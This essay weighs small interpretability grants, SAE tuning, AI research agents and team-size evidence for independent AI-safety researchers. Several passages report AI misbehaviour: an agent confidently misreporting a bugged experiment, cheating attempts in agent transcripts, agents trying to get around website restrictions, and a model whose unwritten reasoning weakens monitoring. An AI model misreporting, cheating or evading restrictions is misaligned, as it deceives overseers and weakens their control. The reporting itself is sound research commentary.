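Not all grants for newer ideas led to visible results. Kunvar Thaman asked for $15,000 for *Exploring feature interactions in transformer LLMs through sparse autoencoders* and received $8,500. He planned to switch off latents in one layer, see which latents changed in the next, and use those links to find circuits. He also wanted to group related latents into manifolds and study how features change during training. The proposal contained more than a dozen research questions, surely too many for $8,500.

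Marcus Abramovitch, who gave the whole amount, thought the project, if it succeeded, would yield perhaps ten times as much research per dollar as most others he saw. Thaman hasn't reported any results on Manifund. At least one of his questions was good, since Sam Marks and colleagues published a method in 2024 for finding circuits made of SAE latents.

Thane Ruthenis's project is much more ambitious. He thinks that any efficient mind will divide the world into roughly the same concepts, and that a mathematical theory of those divisions would let researchers interpret an AI's model of the world automatically. His early proposal on Manifund started from fundamental physics. He asked for between $22,500 and $180,000 and expected to reach applications after about two years. Donors have given him about $52,000.

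At the end of 2023, Ruthenis expected solid intermediate results by the end of 2025. In September 2025, *Research Agenda* reported that he was fairly satisfied with his progress and introduced a series of posts about his plan. His undated update on Manifund divides the work into five steps:

1. Define mathematically what a well-structured world-model is.
2. Specify an algorithm that turns data into one.
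3. Make sure the algorithm is safe.
4. Find a version that a computer can run in a reasonable time.
5. Write the code.

Ruthenis hasn't finished the first step, which he considers probably the hardest. He gives himself a 50% chance of completing the theory within 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2028. He acknowledges that there are no empirical or formal metrics for his progress on the first step, so a donor can't tell whether the theory is nearly complete or will never work. One commenter on Manifund was impressed by Ruthenis's writing and conversation but had little confidence in their own judgement of theoretical research.

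### The grants side by side

| Grant | Aim | Type | Money | Published output | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glen Taggart | Better SAE training | Tool-tuning | $55,025 | No public write-up since the grant | ProLU, which came earlier, is a baseline and a reference |
| Tom McGrath | Compare training methods, release SAEs | Tool-tuning | $4,025 | None reported on Manifund | None known |
| Joseph Bloom | Independent research | Software | $25,000 | SAELens, work on Gemma Scope | Widely used |
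| Neuronpedia | A game at first | Software | $2,500 | Open-source interpretability tools | DeepMind and Anthropic use them |
| SAELens and related projects | Continued development | Software | $6,800 | Maintained library | Already in use before the grant |
| Bryce Meyer, including TransformerLens | Open-source tools | Software | $80,000 in two grants | Maintained library | Already in use before the second grant |
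| Logan Smith, with separate support for Hoagy Cunningham | Language-model tools, then SAEs | Newer idea | About $160,000 to Smith | 2023 SAE paper | SAEs became a major research area |
| Alex Turner's team | Steering vectors | Newer idea | $155,411 in two grants | Blog posts and two papers | A standard method and baseline |
| Four MATS scholars | Scale up gradient routing | Newer idea | $16,047 | One paper | A research agenda and two further projects |
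| Kunvar Thaman | How SAE latents interact | Newer idea | $8,500 | None reported on Manifund | None known |
| Thane Ruthenis | A theory of world-models | Newer idea | About $52,000 | A series of posts | None yet |

Some tool grants and some grants for newer ideas succeeded, while others of each kind had no visible result. The difference is sharper within the tool grants. All four software grants supported something that many people use, but neither of the two grants for better SAE training has led to a public result. If two of these six grants were bound to produce nothing public, both would be the SAE training grants by chance 1 time in 15. That is weak evidence, especially since nobody would have thought to divide the grants this way before seeing the results. But the difference is plausible, because a library can be useful without having to beat its rivals on a noisy benchmark, as a new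 SAE design usually must.

Plans also changed a good deal. Smith's stipend was for other tools, Neuronpedia began as a game, and Taggart's research focus changed, so he completely rewrote his proposal before anyone donated. Manifund advises its regrantors to "Fund people, not projects", and the reasons given for these grants mostly follow that advice. Abramovitch funded Thaman mainly because he knew from many conversations that Thaman was very smart. Someone without such contacts needs another way to show what they can do, such as a small tool improvement like ProLU.

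### Working alone

Teams developed all three of the newer ideas that led to papers. Taggart, Thaman and Ruthenis mostly worked alone, and none of them has announced a paper from his grant. Whether a project had a team matches these outcomes better than whether it was a tool or an idea, but teamwork may not be the cause. Promising projects attract collaborators, and both the gradient routing team and Turner's team had encouraging results before some or all of their funding arrived. McGrath had an experienced collaborator, Bloom, but hasn't reported any results.

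Working alone probably adds risk, though, because when one member of a team has to stop, the others can carry on. When Taggart stopped, the project ended, and his software for testing SAE designs remained unavailable to others. Austin Chen of Manifund replied to his update that similar problems probably affect many independent researchers. One precaution is to publish code and partial results from the first month, even if they are untidy.

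People who work alone also miss things a colleague might have told them. Taggart learned of the older version of his function only after publishing. To get outside criticism, Ruthenis offers $5 to $100 on his profile to anyone who finds a hole in his agenda or supplies other useful information. That can catch errors in an argument, but it can't replace someone who knows the project well and asks about it every week. Abramovitch noted that independent alignment research without a mentor doesn't have "a fantastic track record", and hoped the grant would help Thaman get into a programme like MATS.

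Pay is another difficulty. Taggart's salary worked out to $108,000 a year. Chen thought the usual rate for junior independent researchers in AI safety was about $100,000, which he considered rather low because most of them could probably earn about $190,000 in an entry-level job at Google. Habryka's rule of thumb for LTFF stipends was industry pay minus 30%, which would be $133,000 based on the Google figure. He also thought self-employed people should generally receive 20% to 40% more than employees to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. A researcher on a five-month grant also has to start looking for more money well before finishing the work.

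Many funders don't expect grantees to stay independent for long. Nanda was more comfortable with Taggart's grant because independent research didn't seem to be Taggart's long-term plan. The Manifund proposal *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, on SAE latents that are active together, warns that two team members might leave for MATS or safety jobs and calls this "probably a good outcome". By that standard, a grant can succeed without producing a paper. A researcher who wants to be hired should therefore consider how well a project would show their abilities to an employer, as well as how useful it would be to the field.

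### What eleven cases can and can't settle

These grants are a small and heavily selected sample. The LTFF accepted 19% of applications (159 of 825) between May 2023 and March 2024, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the grants they highlight are probably unrepresentative even of the accepted ones. Manifund's retrospective is a fundraising post, for which its staff asked Claude to rank their past grants and then wrote about six of the best.

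Manifund argues that a few successes can justify a programme because returns are so uneven. Its main example is Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory. Regrantors funded Timaeus's launch with $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received a $160 million grant. Manifund estimates that its early contribution would now be worth $7.6 million if it had been an investment, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting in total.

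Timaeus is a strong example of a conceptual bet that attracted other funders. But the estimate measures how much money the organisation raised, which shows only that later funders believed in the work. The founders also built an organisation, which is different from one person doing six months of research. Even if one success justifies the whole programme, someone choosing a project still needs to know how many similar bets failed, and a list of successes doesn't include that.

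It is also hard to know what would have happened without the grants. Anthropic published its SAE results anyway, and Bloom had already worked independently for six months before Manifund funded him. The LTFF could produce better evidence from its own records. It raised its standards at the end of 2022, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28% of its earlier grants that year would not have met them. The fund could compare those grantees' later careers with those of people it narrowly rejected in 2023. The two groups would have had similar ratings, so a large difference would suggest that the money mattered.

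Funders have become less enthusiastic about the kind of project Taggart proposed. By 2024, the LTFF had raised its standards for interpretability grants, partly because the field had found other sources of money. In its review of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS said it planned to make interpretability a smaller part of its portfolio. Nanda's first three grants on Manifund, worth $70,000, were all for SAE projects. Since then, his only grant with SAEs in the title has been one of $6,800 for SAELens.

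Nanda's recent grants have funded work on more practical problems. They include $19,200 for research on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from apparently unrelated data, and $7,900 for ways to reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training signal. Two more grants, worth $20,400 together, went to interpretability research in the first half of 2026. It is too early to judge their results.

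Individuals can still get funding. Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and *Find funding fast* reports that Leo Gao, whose essay defends ambitious interpretability, had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical safety work. At Taggart's rate, $10,000 would last less than a month. Someone who already has an income could spend it on about 3,500 H100 hours at November's prices, far more than most of the projects in this table needed.

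## What one person can add beside laboratories and AI agents

In 2024 Taggart planned to spend five months trying out ideas for better SAEs. By early 2026 an AI agent could do much of that work overnight. Chanin gave Claude Opus 4.6 a server, a file of instructions and the goal of raising SAE scores on SynthSAEBench, the artificial data set with known features. In each "research sprint", Claude picked an idea, wrote the code, trained SAEs and reported the result. A simple loop then restarted it for the next sprint.

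Claude started from an F1 of 0.88, the score of the best SAE in the benchmark's paper. By morning it had reached 0.95. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, it reached 0.97, about the same as ordinary probes trained on the correct labels. MCC, the score for the latents' directions, rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin estimates that even a perfect encoder would reach an MCC of only about 0.87 with so few latents. Each SAE took about 20 minutes to train, so two days on one GPU allowed at most 144 runs. Renting an H100 for that long would cost about $136 at November's prices, plus a Claude subscription.

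Two of the changes were already options in Chanin's code, including one that starts training with extra active latents and gradually removes them. But Claude found two others in published papers without prompting. One gives more weight to the examples the SAE handles worst, and it helped slightly. The other adapts a 2010 sparse coding algorithm that Chanin had never heard of.

### An encoder from 2010

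The algorithm speeds up an older one called ISTA (iterative shrinkage and thresholding). ISTA starts with a fixed dictionary D and looks for a sparse list of values z that reconstructs x. It repeats one step:

z ← shrink(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz))

The current error is x − Dz. Multiplying it by Dᵀ measures the error along each dictionary direction, and η sets the size of the correction. The shrink function moves every value towards zero and makes the smallest exactly zero. ISTA can need many steps, so Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun built LISTA, a neural network that uses only a few. *Learning Deep ℓ0 Encoders* (2015) describes how training adjusts the network's matrices and thresholds until those few steps give a good approximation of the full solution.

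An ordinary SAE encoder is like one step of this process, and a second step could help. Suppose two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (1, 0), so only the first feature is present. Reading along the two directions gives 1 and 0.8, although the second value should be 0. These values reconstruct the activation as (1.64, 0.48), an error of (−0.64, −0.48). Reading the error along the same directions gives corrections of −0.64 and −0.8. Claude's version multiplies the corrections by 0.3 and adds them to the original values, which gives about 0.81 and 0.56. The wrong latent loses 30% of its value and the right one 19%, so BatchTopK is less likely to keep the wrong one.

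*Learning Efficient Structured Sparse Models* (2012) attributes LISTA's accuracy to this effect, known as explaining away. BeFOND uses it too. Claude got the best results with a single correction. More than three corrections made the SAE reconstruct better but track the true features worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen a similar failure in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which also have a more elaborate encoder and improved their reconstructions by exploiting interference between features.

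Chanin was surprised that Claude could train the encoder and the dictionary together, since Gregor and LeCun had trained only the encoder. But *Learned Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2017) mentions an earlier LISTA autoencoder trained directly on the sparse coding objective. Another interpretability researcher commented that people working on SAEs already knew about such algorithms in 2024. Claude's achievement was therefore to notice that an old idea fitted a new problem and make it work. Researchers adopted ProLU and TopK for SAEs in the same way.

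A second researcher had run Claude agents on the same task two weeks earlier and reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method. It checks each active latent after encoding and asks whether the reconstruction needs it. If r is the error, a the latent's value and d its direction, the score is

r·d + a||d||²

This measures the part of the activation along d that the other latents don't explain. In the example, it is 0.36 for the right latent and exactly 0 for the wrong one, so the method removes the wrong one. An ordinary probe reads each feature separately and can't make this comparison, which is probably why the method beat the probes.

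### Whether the gains are real

Neither result has clearly carried over to a language model. The second researcher hadn't tried the method on one, although it needs no retraining. With a weight of 0.3, Claude's encoder seemed to break SAEs trained on language models. With smaller weights, Chanin couldn't distinguish any benefit from noise, and a proper test would cost $1,000 or more. BeFOND's gain on Gemma-2-2B suggests that better encoders can help on real models, but BeFOND is a different method.

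An agent that tests many ideas will also find many false improvements. The chance that at least one useless change looks like an improvement is about 40% when 20 are tested and 97% when 144 are. The researcher who commented on the older algorithms had used AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, to design probes, and found that a large early gain came from "climbing randomness", so that team reported its main results on separate data. In a well-known experiment by Andrej Karpathy, an agent's last improvement to a small language model was a new random seed.

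Seed noise is low on SynthSAEBench, so the greater risk is that Claude overfitted to the quirks of one artificial data set. Chanin suspects it did and planned to build several more data sets with different properties. Chanin thinks the search is worthwhile even if 90% of such gains are noise, as long as the rest contain a real insight.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a larger experiment with the same weakness. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher and 1 if it did as well as it could have with correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five further days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. Their best method, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics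 and 0.47 on coding. It gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

By August 2026 the results were stronger. Anthropic had Claude work on ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery, and usually measured each with three to five benchmarks. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison isn't fair, because the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their methods after seeing results. Still, the results show that agents can find improvements that transfer when they have several measures.

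### What is left for a human tuner

A person who changes a loss function, trains a few SAEs and compares the scores now competes with a program that can do the same all night. A forum commenter had predicted this, noting that training six small SAEs on Gemma-2-2B would cost about $1, so agents could test many ideas cheaply. The hours that Taggart's grant paid for would allow far more trials today, and a laboratory or another individual could run the same search.

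Agents still depend on published ideas. In Anthropic's August study, 98% of Claude's proposals for reducing flattery used one published technique, in which a model trains on its own better answers. Claude improved it by using steering to produce cleaner examples, but human researchers had devised both methods. An agent is now more likely to find and improve a new idea that someone publishes, and a person who refines an existing idea is more likely to duplicate an agent's work.

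People also have to check what agents report. In one of Chanin's sprints, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently concluded that the idea had failed. Claude also tended to build on its first successes instead of trying something very different. Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from its August study. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) calls the field "a dream problem for research agents" because experiments run entirely on computers and can test causes directly. Tan thinks the bottleneck has moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. Tan's system, MechEvalAgent, checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings generalize.

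Agents are less reliable when they have to interpret evidence. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text and tax filings, and asked them to find the best latent for each in an SAE with 131,072 latents. The agents wrote their own test passages and compared candidates before choosing. The best agent score for separating a concept from similar text was 93 out of 100, close to the 99 for latents chosen by experts. But the best agent score for steering the model with the chosen latents was 31, compared with 58 for the experts' choices. Agents often misread their own measurements. Scores rose with the models' general ability (rank correlation 0.80), so newer models have probably narrowed the gap.

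The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that mechanistic tools don't yet give interpretability agents clear gains. This suggests that a more useful kind of tuning would be to redesign a tool so that an agent can use the evidence it produces, then measure whether the agent finds more hidden behaviours. An individual could try this on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues released.

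### Whether conceptual work is safer

AI has now proved major open conjectures in mathematics, so a problem's depth or difficulty no longer protects it from automation. It matters more whether an agent can tell when it has succeeded. A conjecture is an exact statement, and other people or a computer can check its proof, but nobody has an equally clear test for a complete explanation of a neural network. Anthropic chose its April problem because it had a single objective score, and noted that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

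Some conceptual bets are easier to automate than others. Agents could work on a theorem in singular learning theory, a known mechanism in a toy network or a complete explanation of a tiny model, because each offers a clear way to check the answer. The question of whether features are the right units to look for is harder to hand over, because an agent would first need a way to recognise a better answer. This is awkward for individual researchers, since a clear test keeps a bet from drifting but also makes it easier to automate.

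The protection may not last. Anthropic hopes that better methods for supervising strong models will eventually let agents learn to judge less tidy research, and it suggests that many cheap experiments could make up for poor research taste. For the next six months or so, a person can probably add the most by turning a vague question into a good test and letting agents attempt it. This takes conceptual skill, but the researcher no longer has to run every experiment personally.

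### What laboratories do better

Laboratories have more computing power and more engineers, as Nanda warned when funding Taggart. They can also test ideas at a scale that outsiders can't. Anthropic was able to test its agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 and learned that it gave no clear benefit in production. An outsider would have had only the encouraging results on small open models.

Access to the strongest models matters even more for current safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Reading a model's written reasoning may therefore become a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour, and researchers will need to inspect its activations. Only people with access to Claude's activations can do this for Claude. The interpretability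 team also investigates incidents in which Claude has misbehaved, which often requires finding out what the model was representing when it acted.

Individuals can study open-weight models, but they can't be sure that frontier models have the same problems in the same form. A solo project to improve monitoring of frontier models would face well-equipped competitors and might never get a proper test.

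### What individuals may do better

Laboratories also stop working on some questions. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into understandable parts and explaining how the parts interact. Lindsey writes that it now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new basic research that describes models at other levels. DeepMind's team had already moved away from complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing problems by comparative advantage, and by that standard an individual could reasonably take up an ambitious question that both teams have dropped. They should first find out why the teams dropped it, because a team may do so after learning how hard the question is. Several of Lindsey's reasons, however, concern urgent safety needs and don't imply that the older questions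 were bad.

Audits suit individuals well. Chanin's benchmark audit didn't require a better SAE or a frontier model, and it changed which scores a careful researcher should use. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends that anyone proposing a new design also train three near-random SAEs, like those in its own tests, for comparison. Training all three on 300 million tokens each would cost about $27.

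An auditor could also investigate why *Sanity Checks* reversed an earlier ranking. On SynthSAEBench, with 100 active latents, TopK scored 0.83 for how closely its directions matched the true ones, and Matryoshka scored 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first on the same benchmark. The two teams measured similarity differently, and *Sanity Checks* reused settings from its own earlier experiment, so either difference could explain the reversal. An SAE on this benchmark costs less than a dollar, so one person could find the cause within a week. The answer would affect which design people build on and which they give agents as a starting point.

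Outsiders can also audit how AI agents behave. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published volunteers' investigations of agents' activity on public websites. Its *Research* page lists one from October 2026, which found that agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models had tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark tests, though it didn't establish that any attempt succeeded. Work like this requires patience and public records, and outsiders may find it easier than a company's staff to publish embarrassing results.

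Negative results are another neglected contribution, though laboratories publish some. Chanin writes that Claude tried plenty of ideas that failed, but doesn't list them. Other people's agents will probably try many of the same ones. A public record of failed ideas, with code, could prevent a good deal of repeated work. A researcher would have to check the failures for bugs as carefully as the successes, or the record might discourage people from trying good ideas.

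Shared infrastructure now has to serve agents as well as people. Anthropic has released the software that ran its August experiment, so an individual needn't build a system for running agents. The greater need is for data that agents can't see while they search, and for independent checks afterwards. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes reliability at scale as an open problem, because explanations can be brittle and verification still takes a lot of resources. The set of varied artificial models that Chanin proposed would be a good project for one person, since it would be useful whichever SAE design researchers prefer.

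### Whether small teams make better bets

People sometimes argue that individuals should take large risks because small teams produce more original science. The main evidence comes from Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, which *Nature* published in 2019. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Their measure of disruption for a paper is

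D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. A paper scores close to 1 if it makes people stop citing its references, and close to −1 if people always cite it together with them.

In a 2017 preprint, Wu and colleagues found that solo authors were about as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. People who work alone could differ from those who work in teams, so the researchers also compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, and nearly two thirds of the effect remained.

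Two findings in the preprint make the lesson less applicable to a grant-funded interpretability researcher. The pattern didn't hold consistently in engineering and computing, where much important work appears at conferences that the data didn't cover. And small teams with funding from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers or the need to keep to a funded plan might explain this.

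Later work disputes the effect. Alexander Petersen and colleagues (*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, 2024) adjusted for growing reference lists and other changes, and found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. The difference between teams of 2 and 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations. Lin, Li and Wu (*Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, 2025) replied that Petersen's team had counted citations for only five years. Small teams' work takes longer to gain attention, and their advantage returned when Lin and colleagues counted citations for ten years or more. Leibel and Bornmann (*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, 2025) ran a large set of plausible statistical models and found a robust advantage for small teams, but doubted that it was large enough to matter in practice.

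The most serious criticism is that the measure makes larger teams look less disruptive because they cite more references. Suppose each paper that cites a study has a 3% chance of also citing any given one of the study's references. If the study has 5 references, 14% of the citing papers will cite at least one of them. If it has 30, 60% will. If we ignore R, the longer reference list alone lowers the study's score from 0.72 to −0.20.

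In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) randomly removed references until teams of every size had similar lists. Small teams' advantage in disruption then reversed, whether citations were counted for 2 years or 30. Huang and Xie also devised a measure that considers one reference at a time, and it identified prize-winning and other recognised breakthroughs better than the original measure did. By the new measure, disruption rose with team size in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. None of these studies assigned people to teams at random, so the link may partly reflect good ideas attracting collaborators. But the evidence no longer supports the claim that working alone makes a bold idea more likely to succeed.

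### Time to fail

There is better evidence that patient funding encourages risk. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009 working paper, published in a journal in 2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) typically appoints investigators for five years, usually renews them at least once and lets them change direction. It describes its policy as "people, not projects", much as Manifund does. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funds a specific project for three to five years and is less forgiving of failure.

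Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended largely on grants such as the NIH's. Excluding people without good matches left 69 investigators and 348 controls. They gave more weight to controls who resembled the investigators and compared how each group's output changed. HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number of papers in the top 1% by citations by about 97%. Investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, and they moved further from their old topics. One would expect more papers at both extremes if the investigators were taking larger risks.

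The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and the selection committee may have chosen people who were already about to do bold work. HHMI investigators also had generous budgets and didn't publish more papers per dollar. The most important limit for an individual is the timing, because the two groups' output was similar for about three years and HHMI investigators began to pull ahead only after four or five. A six-month grant gives a researcher far less time than that, even if the funder says failure is acceptable. Someone with a part-time job and no deadline may have conditions closer to HHMI's than a full-time grantee does.

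### An expected-value comparison

A simple formula can help to show which beliefs favour each kind of project:

V = p · g · (1 − d) · a

p is the chance that the project succeeds, g is the size of the gain if it does, d is the chance that others would do it anyway, and a is the chance that the gain matters for safety. The inputs below are invented. In this example, tuning has a good chance of a small gain that others may well find, and the conceptual bet has a small chance of a large gain that few others are pursuing.

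Tuning: 0.4 × 1 × (1 − 0.6) × 0.1 = 0.016

Bet: 0.02 × 20 × (1 − 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.036

The bet comes out 2.25 times as valuable, but changing any one input far enough would make the two equal.

| Input | Tuning | Bet | The two are equal if the bet's input is | Or if tuning's input is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, p | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Size of gain, g | 1 | 20 | 8.9 | 2.25 |
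| Chance others do it anyway, d | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chance it matters for safety, a | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.225 |

In this example, p times g is 0.4 for both projects, and a is also the same for both, so the bet's whole advantage comes from d. Estimates of what laboratories and agents will do anyway therefore matter at least as much as estimates of the project's own chances. If agents raised d for tuning from 0.6 to 0.9, the value of tuning would fall to 0.004. Using agents might also double the researcher's own chance of success, but that would raise the value only to 0.008. If agents worked on the conceptual question enough to raise its d to 0.9 as well, the bet's value would also fall to 0.004.

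It is easy to underestimate d, the chance that others would make the discovery if the idea works. This may be higher than the chance that they would start a random project, as ProLU's overlap with Gated SAEs suggests. Several people can also have the same good conceptual idea at once, as happened with SAEs. But an early result still has some value if others would have needed another year.

The gain from a successful bet, g, is even harder to estimate. A g of 20 could mean that nearly every success is worth about 20, or that 90% are worth 2 and 10% are worth 182. In the second case, almost all the value depends on a 0.2% chance of an enormous success. A funder with hundreds of grants might accept those odds. An individual who doubts that the rare successes would be so large should use a lower g, and a g below 8.9 favours tuning.

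The weakest input for tuning may be a, the chance that a better frontier matters for safety. Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant gain in probing from newer SAE designs, so 10% may be too high. At 3%, tuning would be worth 0.0048. A change that fixes a known flaw and passes a practical test deserves a higher figure, and an audit might too. With a 60% chance of success, a gain of 1, a 30% chance that others do it anyway and a 10% chance that it matters, an audit would be worth 0.042, slightly more than the bet. Because these inputs are invented, such a small difference is no reason to prefer the audit to the bet.

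The formula also leaves out what the researcher learns. Suppose a job in the field would let someone do work worth 0.1 on the same scale. If finishing a tuning project raised their chance of getting such a job by 25 percentage points, that would add 0.025 to the project's value. If a bet raised the chance by 5 points, that would add 0.005. Both totals would then be 0.041. For a beginner, the effect on later work can easily matter more than the project itself.

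Agents may also change that calculation, because an employer who knows that Claude can improve a benchmark overnight will probably be less impressed by a better frontier than they would have been in 2024. If tuning raised the chance of a job by only 10 points, the total for tuning would fall to 0.026. A beginner can still learn a lot by training SAEs, but could show more skill by catching an agent's false improvement, explaining why it appeared and designing a test that would have exposed it.
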